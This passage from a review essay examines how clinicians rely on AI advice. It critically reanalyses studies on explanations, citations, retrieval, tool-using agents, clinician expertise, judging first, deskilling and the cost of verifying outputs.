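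The melanoma example also shows that the steps may relate only loosely to the answer. The output gave the diagnosis before the reasons. One reason had the heading "Pathological Confirmation", although the case description contained no pathology result, only the fact that surgeons had removed the eye partly to obtain tissue.

With 20 cases, the difference between 75% and 80% is one case. If the step-by-step output was right on the 15 cases that the bare diagnosis got right, plus one more, that extra case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points.

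Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation's format from that of GPT-4's accuracy in two ways. First, they used a statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. The odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step explanations as with a bare diagnosis (uncertainty range 1.1 to 2.5). Second, they looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Radiologists were 94.0% accurate on these cases with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with a bare diagnosis and 77.6% without AI. The step-by-step format no longer had a significant effect.

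The researchers note that the second check discards the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. It also leaves less data, so it could miss a real benefit. But the list went from the worst of the three formats to the best by a small margin, which suggests that much of its poor overall result came from worse advice. The first check keeps all the cases but cannot fully correct for GPT-4 making its mistakes on different patients in each format. In another analysis, which adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage of step-by-step explanations over a bare diagnosis was not statistically significant. The explanations may well have helped, but the format alone probably did not add the full 7.2 points.

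The researchers also recorded how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, counting only the first entry on the list.

| GPT-4's output | Bare diagnosis | List | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
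| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning agreed with wrong advice less often than those who saw the list, but as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists to recognise errors is therefore true only in comparison with the list. The reasoning had its clearest advantage over the bare diagnosis when GPT-4 was right for partly wrong reasons. Radiologists accepted 94.0% of these diagnoses, slightly more than when the reasons were correct. If they had been judging each diagnosis by its steps, mistakes in the steps would probably have made them more doubtful.

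The radiologists did not record a first answer, so the study cannot report RAIR or RSR, and these percentages do not show who would have made the same mistake alone. The errors also fell on different cases, so the high agreement with the list's wrong diagnoses may partly reflect which patients those diagnoses concerned.

The researchers suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages radiologists from considering others. This is plausible for the melanoma case. But in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the second was right, so the radiologist only had to read the next entry. The ranking, which GPT-4 produced without calculating explicit probabilities, may have misled radiologists more than the list's apparent completeness did.

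### When a fluent explanation helps

Other experiments have more often found that explanations increase agreement without helping people reject errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with them (37.7%) as without (40.0%). *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), which did not test clinicians, found that persuasive explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 257 medical students and found that explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right but made decisions worse when it was wrong.

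The effect of an explanation may depend on whether readers can check it themselves. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave university students visual puzzles and verbal logic problems. On the puzzles, explanations made students more confident but no more accurate than seeing the AI's answer alone did. On the logic problems, LLM explanations raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5% and helped students correct more of the AI's errors. This difference may partly be because a logic problem gives readers everything they need to test the argument, but the two tasks also used different models.

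A clinician has only some of the information she needs to check a language model's explanation. She can confirm from the record that a patient has asthma, but if the explanation calls a drug the standard treatment, she has to already know whether that is true or look it up. A cited source is meant to supply this missing information.

### How sources get attached to an answer

An LLM can write a reference the way it writes anything else, by predicting what a plausible one looks like. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) tested four models on 36 scenarios about rare diseases without giving them a search tool. None cited a relevant article from PubMed, the main index of medical research.

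Retrieval gives the model real documents to use. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes how developers usually divide guidelines and other texts into short passages. When a clinician asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning by comparing lists of numbers, much as it does to find similar past images. It adds these passages to the prompt before the model writes its answer. Developers can update the library without retraining the model.

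The model still writes the citations, though, and may cite sources that the search did not retrieve. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), this was true of 10.2% of the references from GPT-4o and 37.8% of those from the smaller Llama 3.1.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* sets out three questions to ask of any citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the decision at hand. Software can answer the first by looking the source up. A busy clinician is most likely to skip the second, because many citations point to a whole article or a long section of a guideline. The third needs clinical judgement, since a sound trial in young adults may apply poorly to a man of 82. Primary care physicians interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* described checking an LLM's references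 as a way to feel secure about its output.

One remedy is to show the exact words that support each claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer 222 questions from four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models were told to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the guideline. Another LLM then judged whether the quotations supported every part of the claim.

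| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Most of the larger models could copy text accurately but often quoted too little of it. A claim might give a drug, a dose and the patients who should take it, while the quotation mentioned only the drug. The claim could still be right. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. But a doctor who saw only the original quotation could not tell whether the dose was right, and a genuine quotation about the right drug might discourage her from checking.

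### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues used CORA, an assistant that answers dermatology questions, to study how citations relate to physicians' decisions. For their experiment, CORA searched 72 European guidelines and a standard textbook. One model planned the search, and if it judged the retrieved passages insufficient, it rewrote the query and searched again, up to three rounds in all. A second model received the ten best passages, chose an answer and listed the passages it had used. Physicians saw the answer and those listed passages, but no written reasoning.

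Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each one, they answered alone, saw CORA's answer, rated whether each cited passage supported it, and then kept or changed their own answer. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians' use of CORA's advice varied sharply with how they had rated the citations.

| Who was right at first | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
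|---|---|---|
| Only CORA: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Only the physician: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed supportive, physicians adopted CORA's answer in 76.9% of the cases where only CORA was right, and gave up their own answer in 65.2% of the cases where only they were right. They were thus only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a cited passage about the right disease or drug can make an answer look well founded without containing the evidence needed to establish it.

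Still, apparent support was a useful sign overall. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians who rated them saw a supporting citation, and on 65.8% of the others. In the 144 disagreements in the first column of the table, physicians ended up with the right answer 101 times, but they would have been right 121 times if they had always followed CORA. Across the whole table, they rejected right advice 61 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice 17 times. They therefore lost more right answers through under-reliance, although over-reliance was the more striking pattern. As with the head CT scans, that balance depends on how often the software is right.

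The researchers did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations, so the table does not show that citations caused the difference. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already doubted her first answer might have been more likely both to find a passage convincing and to switch answers. In that case, hiding the citations might have had little effect on her decision. To test whether citations affect decisions, researchers would have to randomly pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only share their topic.

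The results for wrong advice also depend on just 23 and 25 decisions. The uncertainty range for how often physicians kept a right answer is 17.2% to 52.6% when a citation seemed to support the wrong advice and 79.2% to 100% when none did. The ranges are far enough apart that chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the first range is too wide to predict how many errors a hospital should expect.

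No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the 11.8-point rise in accuracy may have come entirely from the answers rather than the citations. Some of it may also have come from physicians thinking about the question twice. Physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one 23 times. In six of these cases CORA's answer was right, so the physicians cannot have been following it.

The conditions were unusually favourable to careful checking. Physicians had to rate every passage, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. The study used only questions for which CORA had judged its search sufficient, which was fewer than half of those available. On a ward, a doctor might see the name of a respected guideline and not open it at all. (The experiment hid the names of the sources so that they would not influence the ratings.)

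### Agents that show their searches and calculations

An LLM agent can decide to search the literature, run a clinical calculator or examine part of an image, and then use the result in its answer. It automates more of the work than a model that only writes text, because it also chooses and gathers the evidence. Higher automation usually leaves clinicians with less information to work with, but an agent can give them more if it displays each search and its result. This record is also more dependable than written reasoning in one respect, because a log confirms that a search took place, while the model may not have used its written reasoning to reach the answer.

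*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 24-year-old woman with a very fast heartbeat and poorly controlled asthma. A model without tools recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment for her heart rhythm. An agent first considered the same drug, then looked up its safety in asthma, found a guideline that warned against it and recommended verapamil instead. The first model's explanation was accurate about the usual treatment but did not mention the asthma, while the agent's record drew attention to the asthma and gave the physician a guideline to check.

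The study compared OpenAI's o3 with tools (the agent), o3 without tools, and GPT-4o, which answered without showing its reasoning. Three physicians reviewed 315 cases with images from exams, textbooks and similar sources. They preferred the agent's reasoning in 84.1% of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines. In the 50 cases where they rejected its reasoning, the most common problem was that the agent repeated searches or criticised its own work without making progress, which made the record long and hard to follow. In another 15 of the 50, it found relevant evidence but misapplied it.

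The physicians also ranked the three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. Yan and colleagues counted a wrong answer in first place as over-reliance and a right answer in second or third place as a rejection.

| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that physicians ranked first | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| Right answers that physicians did not rank first | 4.6% | 52.9% |

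On these figures, visible tool use greatly reduced the rejection of right answers and barely affected over-reliance, where the difference is small enough to be chance. But the ranking makes both measures hard to interpret. If both versions of o3 were right and the physician ranked the agent first, the other right answer counted as rejected, even if the physician would have been willing to use it. If all three answers were wrong, ranking one first still counted as over-reliance, even if the physician would have used none of them. This could have happened often, because the agent was right in only 34.9% of cases. The physicians also made no diagnoses or treatment decisions of their own, so the study measured which answer they preferred, and a reliance experiment might give a different result.

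It is also unclear how much of the preference came from seeing the tools' output and how much from better answers. The agent was right more often than the version without tools, which was correct in about 22% of cases. An experiment could separate these effects by giving every physician the agent's answers and showing the record of its searches to only half of them. It would need to include cases where the agent made the wrong search or none, since a physician reading a list of searches may not notice that one is missing.

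An agent also does not necessarily give clinicians more information to check. Yan and colleagues chose o3, an older model, because the interfaces of newer models hid the details of which tools the model had used. With those interfaces, a clinician would get the extra automation without the record needed to review it.

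## The clinician's expertise and who judges first

A physician can notice that an agent skipped a search only if she already knows which searches the case needs. What a reader learns from most explanations likewise depends on what she already knows.

Suppose a patient sends two doctors a photograph of oval, scaly patches on his back. Software labels the rash pityriasis rosea, a harmless condition that clears up by itself, and an accompanying paragraph correctly describes the oval shape, the fine scale and the position on the trunk. The first doctor knows that syphilis can cause a similar rash, so she asks whether the patient also has spots on his palms, which would point to syphilis. The second doctor, who has no diagnosis in mind, looks for the oval shape and the scale, finds both and accepts the label.

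Both doctors checked the paragraph against the photograph, but they compared the label with different alternatives. A finding favours one diagnosis over another only if it is more common in the first. If 90% of patients with pityriasis rosea had such patches and 60% of patients with a syphilis rash did (invented figures), the patches would multiply the odds of pityriasis rosea over syphilis by only 1.5. The first doctor used the explanation to check an idea she already had. The second got the idea from the explanation and wasn't considering syphilis, so this doctor was in effect comparing the rash with healthy skin, and the same patches looked almost conclusive.

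Even a doctor who could form her own hypothesis may not do so if she sees the AI's answer first. She may anchor on it, looking for evidence that fits and adjusting too little. Suppose the AI gets 20 of 100 cases wrong, and she would get 15 of those right on her own. If she judges first, she will disagree with the AI in those 15 cases, and each disagreement warns her to look again. If she sees its answer first and accepts it in five of them, she gets only ten warnings, and nothing prompts her to recheck the other five.

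### The same explanations for lay people and physicians

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied expertise, explanation and who judged first in the same study. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin disease. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 photographs shown to lay people and about 79% of those shown to physicians.

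Each participant saw one of four forms of explanation: the AI's prediction and a confidence score, either alone or with a heatmap, similar images, or a short text by GPT-4V, an LLM that can also process images. Half of the conditions were human-first, where participants recorded a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The others were AI-first.

Two of the explanations could only support the prediction. The similar images always had the predicted diagnosis, and GPT-4V had to justify a separate model's diagnosis even when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have made the text sound more confident.

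Lay people's accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points.

| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, so they seem to have made people follow the AI more without helping them judge it. The evidence that LLM text has a different effect from a bare prediction is modest, because the differences for right and wrong advice were statistically significant only in combination. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's account of it, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, gives the preprint's LLM figures, rounded to 13% and 21%.

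LLM text still produced the largest overall gain, because the AI was usually right. On these figures, LLM text would beat a bare prediction as long as the AI was wrong in fewer than about 42% of cases. But nearly all of the improvement came from lay people raising fewer false alarms about harmless moles, on which their accuracy rose by 11.1 points. On melanomas it rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

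Lay people also had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, LLM text still improved lay people's accuracy more than heatmaps or similar images did.

### Did physicians resist wrong advice?

Physicians' results looked quite different. Their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases without AI and about 33% with it. The gains for each explanation are below, in percentage points.

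| Explanation | First diagnosis right | Any of the three diagnoses right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heatmap | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| LLM text | +17.7 | +36.9 |

In the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with a prediction alone. The article does not mention that the prediction's 8.1-point lead over LLM text was not statistically significant in the preprint. The true difference could plausibly range from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 points in favour of the text. Heatmaps came first when any of the three diagnoses could be counted as correct. One apparent advantage of LLM text was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with it than without AI.

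When the AI was wrong, none of the explanations changed physicians' accuracy by more than about 2 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. In Zewe's article, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a non-expert uses the explanation to form an opinion.

This explanation is plausible, but the physicians had very few right answers to lose. Lay people started with an accuracy of about 70%, and wrong advice cost them 14.6 to 21.1 points, or roughly 21% to 30% of their right answers. If physicians had lost the same proportion, their accuracy would have fallen from 11.5% to between 8% and 9%. The experiment could hardly have detected such a drop. Each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions on average, and only about half of the physicians judged before seeing the AI. On these numbers, there were only about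 20 right answers for wrong advice to overturn. (This assumes that both groups were as accurate on the AI's errors as on other cases. If those cases were harder, physicians had even less to lose.)

Accuracy also doesn't change when a physician switches from one wrong diagnosis to another. If a physician first wrote "eczema" for a patient with Lyme disease and then adopted the AI's "pityriasis rosea", she followed bad advice, but her score stayed at zero. Low starting accuracy could therefore account for most or all of the physicians' apparent resistance. A proper test of resistance would require cases that most physicians diagnose correctly on their own, or a count of how often they adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

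Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. Among medical students, who did the same task, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 points higher than among physicians after adjustment for other characteristics. But this comparison has the same problem, because people who know less will more often meet the definition whether or not they defer. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance of getting two given cases wrong without any help from the AI, and would then count as deferential. This also weakens the finding that deferential participants were less accurate to begin with, since the definition partly guarantees it.

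Under-reliance was the clearer problem for physicians. The AI was correct about 79% of the time, yet after seeing its advice they put the correct diagnosis first in only a third of cases. One of their three diagnoses was correct about 60% of the time, so they sometimes listed the correct one second or third. They may have had good reason to be cautious, because they had only a single photograph and could not question or examine the patient. Still, a tool that made these physicians more sceptical would probably have made them less accurate.

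### Expertise in the task at hand

A physician can be an expert at one task and close to a novice at another. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* compared radiologists with internal medicine and emergency physicians, who also read chest X-rays but have less training in it. The 222 participants reviewed eight cases with correct advice, which the researchers labelled as coming from either an AI or a radiologist. Some X-rays had marks showing where the abnormality was.

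The marks raised accuracy by 5.7 points among the internal medicine and emergency physicians and by 3.4 points among radiologists. Only the first gain was statistically significant, which is the basis for the paper's title. But the two gains differ by 2.3 points, and the main analysis did not test whether that difference was more than chance. On the hardest case, the marks seemed to help radiologists substantially too. Whether a clinician would have found the abnormality alone may matter more than whether she is a specialist.

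In the experiment, radiologists were more confident in their diagnoses when they thought the advice came from an AI, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale, so their expertise did not make them warier of it. The other physicians' confidence hardly changed. The experiment included no wrong advice, so it did not test whether radiologists would reject it.

Specialists can also benefit from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added, though individual results varied: 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. One possible reason for the contrast with Xu and colleagues' physicians is that dermatologists know how to check a claim about a mole's border or colour, while primary care physicians may have to take it on trust.

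*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* tested 10 lung cancer specialists and 10 less specialised doctors. The doctors predicted how real patients' cancers would respond to treatment, first alone and then with a model's prediction and an explanation that ranked patient features. Specialists' sensitivity rose from 68% to 83% and the other doctors' from 77% to 90%, so the two groups gained about equally. Overall accuracy rose less, from 57% to 65%, because the doctors also made slightly more false positive predictions. No group saw the prediction without the explanation, so the improvement may have come entirely from the prediction.

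These results don't support a simple rule that novices need explanations and experts don't. A hospital would do better to ask whether a tool's users can usually judge this kind of case without it, and whether they know enough to check the specific claims in its explanation.

### What changes when the AI goes first

Xu and colleagues found no clear difference in final accuracy between the human-first and AI-first designs. The designs differed by 0.5 points for lay people and 2.0 points for physicians. The uncertainty range was about 2 points either way for lay people, but for physicians it ran from 5 points in one direction to 9 in the other, so a moderate effect on physicians remains possible.

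Deference appeared to rise when the AI went first. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher on average, although the increase was not statistically significant for any of the explanations. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with LLM text. That represents only three or four people, because the researchers divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, or about 19 in each.

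According to the preprint's abstract, seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, but the main text does not report accuracy for each order in those cases. The main text also calls the results "clear evidence" for human-first designs. That is too strong, because the study found no change in accuracy and its finding of more deference relied on a flawed measure.

The mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues also gives little sign that order has a large effect, since radiologists went along with altered advice about equally often whether they saw it before or after deciding. The two rates are not fully comparable, because a radiologist who sees the advice first might have made the same mistake without it.

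Judging first probably makes people less likely to follow advice, as it did in the everyday-image experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed. Whether this helps depends on whether they were following too much advice or too little. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study rejected a lot of correct advice, so an extra reason to keep their first answer could have been harmful.

### When outcomes contradict the AI

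*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn from experience when to doubt a tool, under conditions that should have made learning easy. In two experiments, 223 physicians, who averaged more than ten years in practice, each treated 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The physicians saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

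The labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the correct rating to be the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

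| | Effective drug: "high" group | Effective drug: "low" group | Useless drug: "high" group | Useless drug: "low" group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians treated more of the patients whom the AI labeled highly sensitive, and they came to believe that the drug worked better for those patients. In the second experiment, they also concluded that a useless drug was fairly effective.

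Following the labels changed the evidence physicians saw. With the useless drug, the average physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 of them recover. To discover that the drug did nothing, she had to notice that about 5 of the 7 untreated patients had recovered too. In the other group, she treated only about 11 patients and saw about 8 recover. Anyone who remembers how many treated patients recovered, and not the recovery rates with and without treatment, will think the AI was right. The ratings for the "highly sensitive" group were close to 70 in both experiments, which suggests many physicians were judging the drug by how often treated patients recovered.

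An earlier study by Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among internet users. Medical training does not seem to protect people from this mistake, but the experiments could not test clinical expertise itself. The disease was invented, so the physicians had no knowledge to check a label against, like a doctor with no diagnosis in mind. They also didn't know whether anyone had validated the AI. A physician who assumed it had performed well in thousands of patients could reasonably give less weight to 60 new ones, but this would not explain why so many thought the useless drug worked.

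In the first experiment, neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this AI's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug. This is another sign that trust questionnaires are poor predictors of reliance. The physicians always saw the label first. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with a group that has to treat some patients before seeing any labels.

Learning would be even harder on a ward, where feedback is late and incomplete. Individual experience is a poor guide to when a tool fails, so a hospital that wants its clinicians to know will have to compile the results and share them.

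### Making the clinician think first

Designers can use cognitive forcing to try to keep users from accepting an AI's answer too quickly. The software may require users to commit to their own answer first, make them wait for the advice, or show it only on request. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested these designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with people recruited online, not clinicians. The designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. This is a serious obstacle in a hospital, where staff who dislike a step may type anything to get past it.

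Committing to a judgment first also takes time, because the clinician has to work through the case alone and then review the advice. A tool meant to save her work may therefore add to it. The extra work may be worthwhile for a difficult diagnosis but not for every routine prescription. Delaying the advice takes time too, and she may not spend the wait thinking about the patient.

Another approach is to show the clinician the AI's answer immediately, with something to check it against. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested a design that shows the AI's diagnosis next to four X-rays that physicians have confirmed as examples of it. The clinician recalls what the disease looks like and decides whether the new X-ray matches. The name refers to two steps, in which the software retrieves suitable images and the clinician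 recognises the resemblance.

In the experiment, 25 radiologists and 44 other physicians each diagnosed 12 stored chest X-rays, three with each kind of help. The AI was right on two-thirds of the X-rays.

| Help | Physicians' accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis and confirmed examples | 69% | 27% |

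Solomon and colleagues say two-factor retrieval had the highest overall accuracy, at 70%, but that figure covers only the cases where the AI was right. Across all cases, accuracy was about 55% with the examples and 52% with the diagnosis alone. Each figure in the table is uncertain by at least 12 points either way, so the study does not establish that the examples helped.

It is also unclear whether the examples helped anyone catch an error. Physicians were no less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice, and the researchers infer that the physicians relied on their own expertise. But without help, physicians were right on only 24% of those X-rays, so the same objection applies here as to the result from Xu and colleagues. The researchers report a larger benefit when physicians had low confidence in their answers. About 30% of those answers were right with the examples, compared with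 15% with the AI's diagnosis alone. But physicians rated their confidence after seeing the AI's advice, and the advice may have affected which cases they felt unsure about.

Like any display that retrieves only cases with the predicted diagnosis, the design also gives the doctor no alternative diagnosis to compare. Adding confirmed examples of the second most likely diagnosis would provide one. The study did not measure how long the comparison took or whether physicians would want to make it every day.

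Zewe's article suggests that the clinician first enter a hypothesis and the AI then point out other conditions to consider. This resembles Miller's evaluative AI, except that the software would also supply ideas the clinician had missed. Xu and colleagues propose giving a short rationale in routine cases and more evidence, such as similar cases or conflicting findings, when the clinician and the AI disagree. This would reserve the extra work for cases where disagreement warns of a possible error, but it would not help when both make the same mistake.

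### Whether clinicians lose the skill to check

All of these designs assume that the clinician can form a sound judgement of her own. If she relies on a tool for years, that ability may fade. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports on a 2026 opinion article in *JAMA* that predicts this loss of skill and argues that keeping humans in the loop may eventually make care worse. The concern is reasonable, though the prediction is not evidence that skills are declining.

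The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres that had introduced it to detect polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% in the three months after.

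This study used real patients, but it was not a randomised trial. After AI was introduced, the patients examined without it may have differed from those examined before, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the software was off, which would be easier to reverse. Finding polyps in live video may also require different abilities from checking a written diagnosis.

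Even a moderate loss of skill would make clinicians' review less effective. In the earlier worked example, only the clinicians were right at first in 24 cases, and with an RSR of 75% they prevented 18 of the AI's errors. If they could no longer get six of those cases right alone, they would prevent only 13 or 14 errors at the same RSR. RSR would not show the decline, because it leaves out cases that clinicians now get wrong from the start. The hospital would have to track its clinicians' accuracy without the tool.

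One way to do this is to require clinicians to judge first in a random sample of cases, perhaps one in ten. This would give them regular practice and let the hospital measure unaided accuracy, RAIR and RSR in its own patients, with much less work than a human-first rule for every case. Patients in the sample would still benefit from the AI's advice, only slightly later. One in ten may be too little practice to preserve a skill, and finding the right proportion would take a trial that follows clinicians for years.

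## The information a clinician needs to review an output

A clinician who has kept the skill to check a tool still needs information to check it against. Suppose the antibiotic tool recommends a drug for the 74-year-old woman with a kidney infection. Her doctor needs to find out four things before signing the order.

| Question | How the recommendation could be wrong | What the doctor needs to see |
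|---|---|---|
| Were the inputs right and complete? | The kidney test is three days old, and the software never received her records from another hospital | Each value the software used, with its source and date, and a list of what it could not find |
| Does the tool fit this patient? | She has a urinary catheter, and the developers tested the tool only on people without one | Which patients the tool is for, and how it performed on people like her |
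| Does the reasoning agree with other evidence? | A scan shows a stone blocking the kidney, so she needs a procedure as well as a drug | Reasons specific enough to compare with the scan, the examination and the guideline |
| What would change the answer? | A new kidney test would rule the drug out | The facts on which the choice depends, and the drug that came second |

No common form of explanation covers all of this. A ranked list of patient features can expose a wrong input, and a model's record on similar patients helps the doctor decide whether the tool suits the patient. A confidence score helps her decide how closely to check the output, but it doesn't show which part to check. The software can supply its reasoning, but the doctor has to compare that reasoning with evidence the software lacks, such as a scan result that hasn't reached the record or a patient who looks much sicker than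 the recorded numbers suggest.

Stating what would change the answer may take only one line. If the output gives the kidney function level below which the software would recommend a different drug for the patient, the doctor knows which test to repeat. Otherwise, the doctor has to guess which of a dozen inputs to recheck.

### The cost of checking

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation of AI advice is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the advice. A doctor can understand exactly why software chose a drug and still not know whether the drug suits her patient. Fok and Weld add that most decisions cannot be easily verified, whatever the explanation. This would account for many of the experiments in which explanations achieved little.

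Verifying the advice also has to cost less than doing the work again. If it doesn't, the doctor may as well ignore the software or, more likely on a busy day, skip the check. Suppose she needs *T* minutes to choose an antibiotic unaided and *C* minutes to check a recommendation. In a share *f* of cases, the check raises a doubt and she has to work through the whole case anyway. Checking then takes *C* + *f* × *T* minutes on average, so it saves time only if

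*C* < (1 − *f*) × *T*.

Checking an output saves time only if the check takes less than 8 minutes, assuming the full job takes 10 minutes and one check in five raises a doubt that requires doing the full job as well. The average time per patient is 5 minutes with a 3-minute check and 11 minutes with a 9-minute check.

The formula accounts only for time, so a quick but useless check easily satisfies it. For example, glancing at the drug's name takes a second but catches almost no errors. A good explanation has to shorten the check without letting more errors through.

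How much an explanation helps a doctor check an output depends on what the software reports. If it reports that a urine sample from last March grew a resistant bacterium, the doctor can open the laboratory report in seconds, though finding it unaided might have taken much longer. Marking a small bleed on a brain scan saves work in the same way. But if the software reports that nothing in the record argues against a drug, the doctor can confirm this only by reading the record. Explanations therefore help least when the software reports that nothing is wrong, which is the kind of output that leads to omission errors.

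### Why more information can defeat review

Every extra item on the screen makes an output harder to check. Since January 2025, US rules have required certified health-record software to offer its users 31 facts about each predictive tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the regulation of medical AI. At ten seconds per fact, a doctor would need more than five minutes to read them all, which is most of the eight minutes the doctor in the example can spare. She could also easily miss the one fact that matters for her patient among the other 30.

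Most of the information a clinician needs to review an output is the same for every patient. She needs to learn only once which hospitals supplied the training data, or she can leave that to a hospital committee. But she needs to know how old a patient's kidney test is each time she reviews an output that relies on it.

Designers can also disclose information in tiers, with a short summary on top and the details behind a click, but people often don't click. In the experiments by Lyell and colleagues and by Levy and colleagues, participants could open the information that exposed a mistake from the screen they were on, and many still accepted the mistake.

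It therefore makes sense for the contents of the top tier to depend on the patient's situation. The date of a blood test can normally stay among the details, but it belongs in the top tier when the result is three days old and the dose depends on it. A note that the developers never tested the tool on people with catheters should appear for this woman but not for patients without one. To do this, developers have to turn general statements about the model into checks that the software runs on each patient, which works only for problems they have foreseen.

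### What clinicians ask for and what they open

In *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues asked intensive care and emergency clinicians what would make a predictive model's output useful to them. The clinicians wanted to know which facts about the patient had driven a prediction, so that they could compare it with their own judgement. They also wanted to know how certain the model was and in which situations it might fall short.

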